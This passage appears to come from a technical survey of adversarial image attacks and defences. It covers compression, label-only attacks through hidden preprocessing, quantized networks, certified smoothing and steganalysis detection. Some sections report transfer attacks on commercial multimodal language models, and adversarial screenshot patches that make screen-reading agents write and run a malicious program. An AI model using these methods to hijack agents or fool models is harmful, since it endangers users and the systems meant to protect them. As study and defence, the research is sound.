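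| HiFiC, realistic | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% |
| CRDR, realistic setting | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |

The results for Hyperprior show that testing a defence with a single attack can be misleading. When Räber and colleagues computed gradients directly through Hyperprior, accuracy stayed at 78.8%, which made the defence look perfect. Replacing those gradients with random noise gave almost the same accuracy, so they contained no useful information. However, an attack that used gradients from a network imitating Hyperprior broke the defence.

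CRDR is harder to dismiss, because its more realistic setting was more robust than its less realistic one in every comparison. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism protects the classifier rather than merely hiding the gradient. But ten attack steps were too few to measure how much it protects. On 5,000 pictures, accuracy with the realistic setting fell from 36.1% after ten steps to 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. At 8 levels it fell from 24.4% to 6.5%. The less realistic setting ended lower, at 7.7% and 1.5%.

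CRDR therefore protects much better than JPEG but probably worse than adversarial training. Räber and colleagues list an adversarially trained network with similar normal accuracy (62.4%) that was still 33.2% accurate under a ten-step attack of 4 levels, and longer attacks usually lower the accuracy of such networks by only a few more points. Adding CRDR in front of 11 already robust networks lowered accuracy in every case. The tests also didn't include a gradient-free attack, which matters because CRDR makes the loss change much more erratically.

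Research on learned compression has also repeated the old mistake of testing a defence only against attackers who ignore it. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) criticises an earlier defence, meant to protect the compression systems themselves, for being tested this way even though the designs of standard compression systems are public.

### Perturbations that protect pictures

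Artists and private individuals can protect their pictures by adding faint perturbations that disrupt AI systems that would edit the pictures or learn from them. Ordinary JPEG recompression works against these owners because it can strip much of the perturbation, especially its fine patterns. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which aims to stop people from training an image generator on someone's photographs to make deepfakes, therefore includes JPEG when computing the perturbation and shifts it towards coarse and medium patterns. *TAFIM* (2021) reports that its protection against face manipulation can survive two rounds of compression at different qualities. Deliberate removal is harder to survive than an ordinary website's compression, because the owner has to choose the perturbation before publishing the picture, while anyone who wants to remove it can try stronger compression, resizing or a newer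 method years later, and needs only one of them to work.

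## How much do a service's hidden preprocessing steps hinder an attacker?

JPEG recompression fails against an attacker who models it, but attackers of a commercial service often don't know whether it resizes, crops or recompresses images, and may see only the final label. A single hidden step can make an ordinary label-only attack up to seven times less effective. In tests, however, attackers could identify such a step with about 50 to 650 queries on average and then recover most of the lost effectiveness. Attackers who compute a perturbation of 8 or 16 levels on their own networks may not need to know the steps.

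### Searching with only a label

The Boundary Attack, which kept only 28% of its successes after rounding in Bu and colleagues' tests, needs only the label from the service. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) start it from a picture that already gets the wrong label. This can be random noise if any wrong label will do, or a photograph of the target class. In each round, the attack takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original picture the same, then a small step towards the original. It keeps the new picture if that picture still gets the wrong label, and otherwise returns to the previous one.

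If the decision boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half the sideways steps should leave the picture misclassified, so the attack shortens its steps when far fewer do. The sideways steps and the steps toward the original are also proportional in length to the remaining distance, so the changes become tiny as the picture gets close to the original.

HopSkipJump, a stronger attack of the same kind, takes a picture near the boundary and sends many copies of it, each with a small random change. It then averages the changes, counting those that produce the wrong label as positive and the rest as negative, and this average points roughly along the gradient.

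Both attacks gather information about the boundary by comparing the labels of nearby pictures. Preprocessing often turns nearby pictures into the same network input, so they must get the same label. If the service crops away the border, for instance, an attacker learns nothing from a query that changes only border pixels.

Rounding can also mislead the attacker. Suppose HopSkipJump adds random changes with an RMS size of 0.02 levels to a picture with fractional colour values. Only about 1.6% of the values cross a rounding cutoff, but each of those moves by a full level. The change that reaches the network has an RMS size of about 0.13 levels, six times what the attacker intended, and its correlation with the intended change is 0.16. With changes of 0.5 levels, the correlation would be about 0.8. These figures come from an original calculation that assumes Gaussian changes and evenly spread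 fractions. If the picture's values are already whole numbers, rounding erases the 0.02-level changes.

### The cost of ignoring one step

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) put one preprocessing step at a time in front of a ResNet-18 and attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, usually with 5,000 queries per picture. The table gives the average Euclidean length, in levels, of the perturbation that HopSkipJump needed to produce any wrong label, with the best attack settings they found for each case.

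| Step before the network | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | – |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 1,280 | 990 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 2,470 | 790 |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 1,070 | 920 |
| Resizing, 1024 to 224 pixels, nearest pixel | 4,210 | 940 |
| Resizing, 1024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 6,500 | 1,530 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 890 | 710 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 2,350 | 380 |

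Bilinear resizing, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of four old ones, produces the sevenfold loss. Ordinary 8-bit rounding has a much smaller effect, lengthening the perturbation by 39% if the attacker ignores the rounding and by 8% if the attacker accounts for it.

These figures depend heavily on the attack's settings. With HopSkipJump's default step setting, 8-bit rounding raised the length to 7,420 levels, almost six times the tuned figure. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a setting 100 to 1,000 times the default was almost always better. This fits the calculation above, in which larger changes mostly keep their direction after rounding. Someone who tested a service using the attack's default settings could therefore easily conclude that the service was well protected when the attack was just badly tuned.

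The losses from cropping and nearest-pixel resizing follow from the share of pixels the service discards. An attacker who spreads changes evenly over a 1024 × 1024 picture wastes most of them, because the service keeps only 224 × 224 pixels. The perturbation should be 1024/224 = 4.57 times as long as necessary, and the measured factor is 4.58 (an original calculation). For cropping, the same reasoning gives a factor of 1.14, close to the measured 1.17.

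With 4-bit rounding and quality-60 JPEG, an attacker who accounts for the preprocessing step needs a smaller perturbation than against the network alone. This is probably because many pixel values or JPEG coefficients in the original picture lie close to a rounding cutoff, where a small change produces a large jump in the rounded value. Some of the difference may also arise because such coarse processing makes some pictures harder for the network to recognise.

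Learned compression was harder to get around. Across eight compression settings, accounting for the compression made the perturbations 37% to 80% smaller when any wrong label counted as a success. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, they were only 4% to 21% smaller in the two settings tested.

### Attacking through a known step

If a service accepts pictures of any size, an attacker can bypass cropping and resizing by shrinking the picture to 224 × 224 pixels before uploading it. The service then has nothing to resize, and the attacker can search directly among the network's own inputs. Afterwards, the attacker computes a full-size picture that shrinks to the successful small one. Resizing only takes weighted averages, so it amounts to multiplying the picture by a matrix M. If v is the perturbation of the small picture, the shortest full-size perturbation that produces it is

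δ = M⁺v,

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M.

With nearest-pixel resizing, δ is as long as v, because each small pixel comes from a single large one. With bilinear resizing, the attacker must spread each change over four pixels, which makes the perturbation about 1.57 times as long on average for these image sizes. The predicted length is therefore about 1,450 levels (an original calculation), close to the 1,530 in the table.

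Rounding and JPEG don't allow this shortcut, because they restrict the network's input to certain values. The attacker instead applies the suspected step to each query before sending it. The service's own rounding then has no further effect, so the attacker knows exactly which change reached the network. HopSkipJump can average these actual changes instead of the intended ones. The attacker then uses a smooth substitute for the step, as in BPDA, to carry the resulting gradient back to the original picture.

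Real services usually combine several steps, and knowing them helps an attacker less than knowing a single step can. Sitawarin and colleagues tested three combinations with QEBA, a label-only attack that searches among fewer, coarser patterns. The attack had to make the classifier output a chosen label. For resizing from 1024 to 256 pixels, cropping to 224 and rounding to 8 bits, accounting for all the steps made the perturbation only 20% smaller. The reduction was about 45% for the other two combinations, which included JPEG or 6-bit rounding, and 67% to 79% for resizing alone. Their conclusion that an attacker who knows the preprocessing does as well as against the network alone therefore applies to some individual steps, but not to these combinations.

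### When four pixels become one

An 8-bit file limits each uploaded pixel to whole numbers, but resizing can turn a whole-number change into a fractional one before it reaches the network. If a service averages four pixels into one, with equal weights, and their red values are 136, 137, 138 and 138, the new pixel's red value is 137.25. The table shows how this average changes when the attacker raises some of the four values by one level each.

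| Values raised | Average | Average after rounding again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 137.25 | 137 |
| 1 | 137.50 | 137 or 138, depending on the software |
| 2 | 137.75 | 138 |
| 3 | 138.00 | 138 |
| 4 | 138.25 | 138 |

If the service averages each group of four pixels into one and keeps the fractions, the attacker can move the network's input in steps of a quarter of a level. The average can take 1,021 values, compared with 256 for a single 8-bit pixel. Large uploads therefore weaken the protection from rounding, since an attacker can deliver changes that rounding would erase in a file of the network's own input size.

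The attacker still has to choose whole-number pixel values. To raise the average of four pixels by 0.25, the formula δ = M⁺v raises each one by 0.25, but rounding erases all four changes when the file is saved. Raising just one pixel by a full level has the same effect on the average and survives saving, though it doubles the perturbation's Euclidean length.

If the service rounds again after resizing, the effect of a change depends on the average before the change. In the example, raising two values lifts the rounded average by a full level, and raising the other two adds nothing. Software that returns the resized picture in an 8-bit format has to round again, while software that first converts the pixels to floating-point numbers can keep the fractions. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the resized picture as continuous. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), a study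 of AI agents that read the screen, defines it as whole numbers.

Attackers can also exploit the scaling step itself. In an image-scaling attack, they hide a second picture inside a large one so that it appears only after the service shrinks the upload. The classifier then labels the small picture correctly, but a person who sees the large one expects a different label. Nearest-pixel resizing from 1024 to 224 pixels per side uses only one pixel in 21, so the attacker can overwrite those and leave 95% of the picture alone. Bilinear resizing uses four pixels for each new one, but still ignores about 81% of the original pixels. Rounding doesn't prevent the attack, because the overwritten pixels can change by many levels. Resizing methods that average every pixel in a block make the attack much harder to hide, since the attacker has to change the whole block.

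### Finding out what the service does

Sitawarin and colleagues also showed how to infer a hidden step using only 8-bit files and the labels that come back. The method tests one guess at a time, such as "bilinear resizing to 224 pixels":

1. Take two pictures with different labels and use binary search to make them more and more alike. After about 40 queries, they differ by one level in a single colour value but still get different labels, so both lie almost exactly on the decision boundary.
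2. Make random one-level changes to both pictures, keeping only those that would not affect the output of the guessed step.
3. Upload the altered pictures. If the guess is right, the network receives the same inputs as before and both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, some of the changes reach the network and will probably push at least one picture across the boundary.
4. Repeat with new changes until a wrong guess would have at most a 1% chance of passing every test.

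Researchers tried to identify the preprocessing steps of image classifiers hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they could check most of their answers against published settings. Each experiment used ten randomly chosen models. Identifying the crop took 52 queries on average, and identifying the JPEG quality took 70. Identifying the resized dimensions took 49 queries if the attacker considered only common sizes, but 632 if the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels.

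Even 632 queries to infer the preprocessing is only about an eighth of the number used to attack a single picture, and the attacker can reuse the result for every later picture. In tests of QEBA with up to 50,000 queries, progress levelled off after about 10,000, and attacks that ignored the preprocessing never caught up with those that accounted for it. However, the attacks on pictures ran against a local copy of the ResNet-18. The hosted models were used only to test whether the preprocessing steps could be inferred, so the study doesn't demonstrate a complete attack on a hosted service.

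Randomness is a more serious obstacle to label-only attacks, because the same image can get different labels on different uploads. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which small amounts of random noise impeded all the label-only attacks available at the time.

### Perturbations that transfer to current models

An attacker can avoid most of the work that hidden preprocessing adds by computing the perturbation on other networks and hoping that it transfers. Recent transfer attacks often let each colour value change by up to 16 levels. Rounding the values when the picture is saved alters each change by at most half a level, or about 3% of that limit.

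*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, an attack on language models that accept both pictures and text. The attack changes a picture until several freely available image networks give it an internal description similar to that of a chosen target picture. At each step it averages the gradient over ten random crops, because the gradients from individual crops differ almost completely even when the crops share most of their pixels. This averaging probably also makes the perturbation less sensitive to a service's own cropping and resizing.

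On 100 pictures with a limit of 16 levels, M-Attack-V2 made GPT-6 Astra describe the target 60% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 61% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 97%. With a limit of 8 levels, it succeeded 44% to 51% of the time on the GPT-6 models, and with a limit of 4, no attack in the study exceeded 20% on them.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, found a similar pattern with a different attack, VISTA. It covers parts of a picture, runs a model on the results, and concentrates the perturbation where covering changes the model's output most. The table gives success rates on 100 pictures for the version that queries the target model itself 121 times per picture.

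| Target model | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 70% |

Perturbations of 4 levels are too weak to transfer reliably. Rounding is unlikely to explain their low success rates, because it can alter a full 4-level change by at most half a level, or an eighth.

Both studies count an attack as successful when another language model gives the two descriptions a similarity score of at least 0.3 out of 1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers VISTA's success rate at 16 levels from 97% to 69% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

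Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-V2, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 9% of pictures in the VISTA study, but against Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 85% in the other study. The studies used different sets of networks to compute the attacks, so the models' robustness may not explain the whole difference.

Common preprocessing hardly affected the VISTA attack. On 50 pictures, its success rate against GPT-5 was 94% without preprocessing, 90% to 96% after JPEG compression at qualities from 70 to 90, and 94% to 96% after resizing. Smoothing lowered the rate more, to 64% with a median filter and 56% when neighbouring pixels were averaged. The attack didn't take these filters into account, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

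Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 attacked pictures by hand through the ordinary web pages of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, without knowing how those services process images. They report an overall success rate of 92%. This shows the perturbations can survive real uploads, but the rate may be too high, because the same version of VISTA averaged 79% in their main test and they don't explain how they selected the 100 pictures.

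### Pictures that hijack screen-reading agents

Some AI agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and issuing mouse clicks and keystrokes. An attacker who can put a picture on the screen, as a desktop background or in a social media post, controls part of the agent's input. Aichberger and colleagues used full access to open Llama 3.2 models to compute pictures meant to make agents running those models write a specific malicious program, which the computer then runs.

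The attack kept pixel values whole from the start by rounding the perturbation after each step, and it limited every change to 25 levels. The attacked patch covered about a seventh of the screenshot, and the calculation included a differentiable version of the agent's resizing. The step size of 0.01 is probably on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it about 2.5 levels, because rounding would have erased steps of 0.01 levels.

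A patch computed for one screenshot and one user request worked every time on that pair. Such patches worked 31% to 100% of the time with new requests on the same screenshot, but never on other screenshots. Patches computed for 12 screenshots and 12 user requests at once also worked on new screenshots with new requests. They produced the exact malicious program every time when the model always chose its most likely next word, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose words more randomly. In another test, the agent first had to navigate to the social media site by itself. The patches then worked on 42% to 67% of attempts with new screenshots when the model always chose its most likely next word.

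In that test, Aichberger and colleagues inserted the patch into the screenshots instead of posting it on the site, so the results don't show whether it would survive the site's resizing and recompression. Changing the model hindered the attack much more than restricting pixels to whole numbers. A patch computed for three Llama models at once worked at least 91% of the time on each of them, but never on a fourth model from the same series.

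## Is a network that computes in 8-bit integers harder to attack?

Many phones and embedded devices also round numbers inside the network, because 8-bit integers take less memory and computation than 32-bit fractions. This rounding makes little difference to how easily an attacker can fool the classifier. 8-bit networks look much safer in some tests, mostly because the rounding hampers the attack's search for a perturbation. Perturbations computed on a different network fool 8-bit and 32-bit versions about equally often.

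### Rounding weights and activations

A network's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Its activations are the intermediate results that each layer computes from a picture and passes to the next. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, describe the rounding scheme that TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on small devices, applies to both. It represents a real number r by an 8-bit whole number q, with

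r = S(q − Z).

The scale S is the gap between neighbouring values, and the offset Z is the whole number that stands for zero. If a layer's activations run from −1 to 2, S is 3/255, or about 0.0118, and Z is 85. An activation of 0.75 becomes 149, which stands for 0.753. Each array of weights or activations has its own S and Z. A layer multiplies 8-bit activations by 8-bit weights, adds the products as a 32-bit integer, and rounds the total to 8 bits for the next layer.

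The device maker rounds the weights once, before any picture arrives. This changes the network slightly but can't erase a perturbation, because the same weights process the original and the attacked picture. Attackers can also exploit weight rounding to plant hidden behaviour. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this by tampering with the rounding tool. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, repair models that behave normally until someone rounds them.

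Activation rounding does depend on the picture, so it could in principle remove a perturbation. But the half-level guarantee for saved images doesn't carry over, because activations can lie right beside a cutoff, as colour values can under coarse rounding. If activations are evenly spread, rounding doesn't alter the average change, but for a change of a tenth of a step, it multiplies the mean square by ten (an original calculation).

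### Small disturbances shrink and large ones grow

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) fed 128 CIFAR-10 pictures and their attacked versions to a Wide ResNet and compared the activations after the first layer, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the original and attacked activations closer together when the attack changed pixels by less than about 3 levels, and pushed them further apart when the changes were larger. That narrower gap for small attacks suggests that the activations were not evenly spread, and that many probably lay near zero, well away from a rounding cutoff.

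A small adversarial perturbation grows as it passes through the network. In a VGG-16 network, the difference between original and attacked activations grew from layer to layer relative to the size of the activations, and it grew faster with fewer bits. In deeper layers, the difference is therefore often large enough for rounding to increase it.

Their remedy limits how much each layer can amplify a disturbance. The limit for a layer is its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change, and the limit for the whole network is at most the product of these constants. With 20 layers and a constant of 1.2 each, a disturbance could grow 38-fold. With a constant of 1 it could not grow at all. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W. Computing this at every training step would take too long, so Lin and colleagues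 add a penalty to the training loss instead:

(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖², summed over the layers.

The penalty is zero when W preserves lengths, meaning all its singular values are 1. It pushes the network towards that state but doesn't guarantee it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with FGSM attacks of 8 levels.

| Activation precision | Ordinary, unattacked | Ordinary, FGSM | With penalty, FGSM |
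|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 51.3% |

Without the penalty, rounding to 5 bits barely lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures but lowered accuracy under attack by 9 points. With the penalty, accuracy on unattacked pictures stayed above 95% at every precision. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, which adds about 10 points even at full precision, and rounding then adds at most 2.7 points.

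The defence did much worse against PGD, which here took ten steps of one level each from a random start. Each pair below gives accuracy under 8-level attacks, first without Defensive Quantization and then with it at 1 bit.

| Training | PGD on the network itself | PGD from another network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% / 4% | 64% / 50% |
| Adversarial, one-step | 43% / 50% | 91% / 92% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 44% / 50% | 83% / 86% |

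On its own, Defensive Quantization gives little protection against PGD, and it makes the ordinary network more vulnerable to transferred attacks, although Lin and colleagues write that it consistently improves robustness to them. It is more useful combined with adversarial training, where it adds 6 or 7 points. The paper's attacks treated the rounding as having a slope of 1, as BPDA does, so a gradient of zero doesn't explain that gain.

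### Comparing 8-bit and 32-bit networks

Lin and colleagues rounded activations to 5 bits or fewer but, according to *Stochastic-Shield* (2021), left the weights as 32-bit fractions, which is not how small devices run networks. *Stochastic-Shield* compares fully 8-bit versions of VGG16 and MobileNetV2 with their 32-bit originals on CIFAR-10. The two versions were about equally vulnerable to FGSM and ten-step PGD with perturbation limits from 2 to 32 levels. One would expect this because rounding steps at 8 bits are about an eighth as wide as at 5 bits, so rounding is less likely to erase or enlarge a perturbation.

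Other tests seem to contradict this. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) attacked small networks designed for microcontrollers, the simple processors in sensors and household devices. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) attacked the same kind of network in a different way. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with the first three rows from *David and Goliath* and the last from *Breaking TinyML*.

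| Attack | 32-bit network | 8-bit network |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, run on each network | 24.7% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, run on each network | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack, computed on the 32-bit network | 6.1% | 29.9% |
| PGD, computed on an imitation | 40.2% | 38.0% |

In the first two rows, the 8-bit network looks almost immune because ZOO changed no pixels and returned the original pictures. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one colour value slightly in both directions and comparing the outputs. If rounding makes the outputs identical, the estimate is zero.

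The Square Attack changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that increase the classifier's error. Here it could change each value by about 3 levels, which is enough to survive rounding at the input. Rounding at the output probably hinders it instead. If the network reports probabilities in steps of 1/256, many small increases in error don't show up in them, so the attack discards the changes that caused them. Running the same attack on the 32-bit network produced images that cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 29.9%. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients by finite differences, 88% of the entries were zero for the 8-bit network, compared with 70% for the 32-bit one.

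They also argue that lower precision moves pictures further from the decision boundary. Their evidence is that the Boundary Attack fooled both networks on almost all pictures, but needed an average RMS perturbation of 6.3 levels on the 8-bit network and only 0.9 on the 32-bit one. But the Square Attack, with perturbations of about 3 levels, fooled the 8-bit network on roughly two thirds of the pictures it would otherwise have classified correctly. Much of the extra distance is therefore probably due to the Boundary Attack's search stalling when its steps become too small to affect the network.

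DeepFool's pictures did transfer badly. The 32-bit network classified 6.6% of them correctly, but a 16-bit version classified 46.1% correctly and the 8-bit version 78.4%. The perturbations had an RMS size of about 0.4 levels, so converting the pictures to 8 bits must have erased part of them. Converting to 16 bits can't have done this, because the steps are far finer. The pictures probably lay so close to the decision boundary that a tiny change in the network was enough to restore the right label.

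Huckelberry and colleagues avoided the search problem by training an imitation network. They sent the target 50,000 pictures, recorded only the labels, and trained an ordinary network on them until it agreed with the target on about 83% of pictures. They then ran PGD on the imitation, with a limit of 8 levels, and sent the resulting pictures to the target. Collecting the labels would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller, though the attacker needs physical access to bypass the camera and feed in pictures directly. The attack lowered accuracy by 47.3 points on the 8-bit network and 44.6 on the 32-bit one. On a second task, detecting whether a person is in the picture, PGD did slightly more damage to the 32-bit network. These results don't support their conclusion that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to 8-bit hardware. The competing attacks, however,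 do work badly on 8-bit networks in particular.

Results at 8 and 32 bits were even closer in a test on networks that interpret brain signals rather than images. *AERIAL* (2026) measured 22.57% accuracy under attack with simulated 8-bit arithmetic and 22.83% with 32-bit. Attacks computed at either precision worked almost as well at the other, and the gradients were nearly identical.

Patch attacks replace a small region of the picture and can change its pixels by any amount, so rounding is unlikely to remove them. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) trained networks to resist such patches. On CIFAR-10, the attacks still succeeded 24.8% of the time at 32 bits, 26.5% at 8 bits and 31.3% at 2 bits.

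### One-bit weights and vanishing gradients

The most striking claims concern networks whose weights can take only two values, −1 and 1. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa reported in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) that such networks resisted several attacks better than ordinary ones, but they suspected that the attacks failed for lack of a useful gradient. Gupta and Ajanthan confirmed this in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020). Under a 20-step PGD attack of 8 levels on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with two-valued weights kept 26.98% accuracy and a VGG-16 kept 47.32%, while their 32-bit counterparts fell to nearly zero. However, attacks computed on a 32-bit network worked better against the two-valued network than attacks computed on the two-valued network itself, which is one of Athalye's warning signs.

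The cause lies in the last step of the calculation. The gradient of the usual loss is

(p − y) · J,

where p is the list of probabilities, y has a 1 for the right label and zeros elsewhere, and J describes how the raw scores respond to the pixels. Networks with two-valued weights can produce very large raw scores. If the right label leads by 40, the probability of a wrong label is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the right label's probability to exactly 1. Its entry in p − y is then zero, and the other entries are too tiny to be of much use.

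Gupta and Ajanthan multiply the raw scores by a positive number β before converting them to probabilities. This preserves the order of the scores, so neither the pictures' labels nor the decision boundary changes. With β = 0.1, the right label's lead of 40 shrinks to 4, and the wrong label's probability rises to about 2%. In one version of their attack, they choose β from the average singular value of J and then ensure that the right label's probability is at most 0.99.

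With this change, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.00% on all five CIFAR-10 networks with two-valued weights. The accuracy of a VGG-16 that also had two-valued activations fell from 78.01% to 0.01%. But on adversarially trained networks, fixing β at 0.1 made PGD weaker than leaving the scores unchanged.

After adversarial training, 32-bit networks even did better. Under the improved attack, a 32-bit ResNet-18 kept 47.17% accuracy, while three versions with two-valued weights kept 39% to 42%.

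Lin and colleagues found a similar false gain in an earlier defence that passed activations through a tanh function, which flattens large values, before rounding them to 2 bits. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 71.03% accuracy under direct attack, compared with 50.51% at full precision. Under attacks transferred from another network, its accuracy fell to 61.57%, below the full-precision network's 65.58%.

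### A statistical guarantee with integer arithmetic

None of these comparisons gives a guarantee, but a device that computes only in integers can still provide one. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) adapts randomised smoothing for such devices. The device adds random whole-number noise to the picture, classifies the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

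The guarantee comes from the overlap between two clouds of noisy pictures, one centred on the original and one on the attacked version. Suppose the network gives the right label to a share p of the first cloud. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, identifies the worst case for the second cloud: the correctly labelled pictures all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Even then, the right label keeps its majority as long as the perturbation's Euclidean length is below

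R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative Gaussian distribution. With noise of 64 levels and a share of 99%, R is about 149 levels. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that is an RMS size of 2.7 levels, but over an Inception-sized photograph it is only 0.29. Zhang and Liang's bound for noise alone can never certify a length above σ, so it would stop at 64.

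The device can't compute p exactly. It first runs the network 100 times to find the most common label, then another 100,000 times to estimate that label's share, and uses a cautious lower limit in place of p. The chance of wrongly certifying a picture is at most 0.1%. If the lower limit is not above one half, the method gives no answer. Lin, Lou and colleagues exclude these cases when they calculate certified accuracy, so a high figure doesn't mean that most pictures were certified.

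They draw the noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, partly because they think the effect of rounding ordinary Gaussian noise is too hard to account for. This seems mistaken, because the proof for ordinary noise covers any classifier, including one that begins by rounding its input. If the picture's pixel values are whole numbers, rounding the noisy input has the same effect as rounding the noise before adding it (an original observation). The better reason for using discrete noise is that some chips can't handle fractions at all.

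Computing in 8-bit integers makes the network faster but not more robust. The 8-bit version had similar certified accuracy to the 32-bit version, but took 56 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture on a desktop computer instead of 194. On an iPhone 11, the 32-bit version took more than eight minutes per picture.

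## Can the whole-number constraint help to detect attacks?

A service doesn't have to classify attacked pictures correctly if it can recognise and reject them. Bonnet and colleagues remark that the simplest way to do this would be to check whether the input is quantised, meaning that it corresponds to whole-number pixel values. This would block most published attacks, since they produce fractional pixel values. Bonnet and colleagues mention the idea to criticise the papers that present such attacks, not as a serious proposal.

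The check multiplies each value on the 0 to 1 scale by 255 and rejects the picture if any result is clearly not a whole number. This stops only attackers who can submit fractional values, for example through an interface that accepts numerical arrays. A decoded 8-bit PNG always passes. An attacker who learns of the check can also round the perturbation with the gradient-guided methods described earlier. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022), in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, report that their rounding adds no extra distortion and works for JPEG files as well as ordinary pixels. The check must come before any resizing, or it would reject legitimate pictures too.

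A whole-number attack can leave a different trace because it must change each colour value it alters by at least one level. Researchers have long built detectors for one-level changes.

### Hidden messages and adversarial changes

Steganography means hiding messages in innocent-looking files, and steganalysis means detecting them. In a picture, the sender typically raises or lowers selected colour values by one level, in a pattern that the receiver can read. Goodfellow and colleagues called adversarial examples "a sort of accidental steganography", and a whole-number attack on a photograph looks similar, with thousands of scattered changes of one or two levels.

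Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a detector can look for pixels that don't fit their surroundings. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) uses one of the oldest methods. It predicts each pixel as half the sum of its four side neighbours minus a quarter of the sum of its four corner neighbours, then averages the prediction errors, with more weight on smooth areas.

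In a patch of clear sky where every value is 137, the prediction is 137, so a pixel that an attack has raised to 138 is off by one level. In foliage, a pixel might have side neighbours of 120, 150, 131 and 160 and corner neighbours of 140, 125, 155 and 138, which give a prediction of 141. The error is 4 levels if the pixel is 137 and 3 if an attack raises it to 138, so the error does not reveal the change.

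This detector misses small changes. In a test on handwritten digits with an ordinary network, using a threshold that produced no false alarms, it detected 98.2% of attacks of about 38 levels but none of those of about 13 levels.

*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses richer statistics. The simpler of its two methods, SPAM, takes the differences between adjacent pixels and measures how often each difference follows each possible pair of preceding differences. Four equal pixels in a row give the differences 0, 0, 0. If an attack raises the third pixel by one level, they become 0, −1, +1. Many scattered one-level changes therefore make such pairs of opposite differences more common than in untouched photographs. SPAM keeps only differences from −3 to 3, which gives 7³ = 343 combinations of three differences.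 It records these separately for straight and diagonal directions, giving 686 numbers per picture. The larger method, SRM, uses 45 different ways of predicting a pixel and produces 34,671 numbers.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues used a separate detector for each attack on ImageNet pictures. With SPAM, the detectors recognised 94% of FGSM pictures at 2 levels, 85% of DeepFool pictures and 68% of C&W pictures. SRM did better, especially when the researchers gave more weight to the pixels that an attack would probably change, which raised the rates to 98%, 95% and 93%.

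### Detecting attacks on photographs

In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet and colleagues repeated the test with whole-number attacks and newer detectors. They attacked EfficientNet-b0, a more accurate network than ResNet-50, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. They applied their own rounding method to every attack except DDN, which doesn't need it.

Three detectors were trained on 15,651 pairs of original and attacked pictures, with FGSM as the only attack. The first applies SRM to the picture's brightness, the second uses SCRMQ1, a colour version of SRM, and the third is SRNet, a neural network designed to find hidden messages. The table gives the share of attacked pictures each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of unattacked ones.

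| Attack | Success | RMS size in levels | SRM | SCRMQ1 | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.7% | 0.74 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD₂ | 88.0% | 0.22 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
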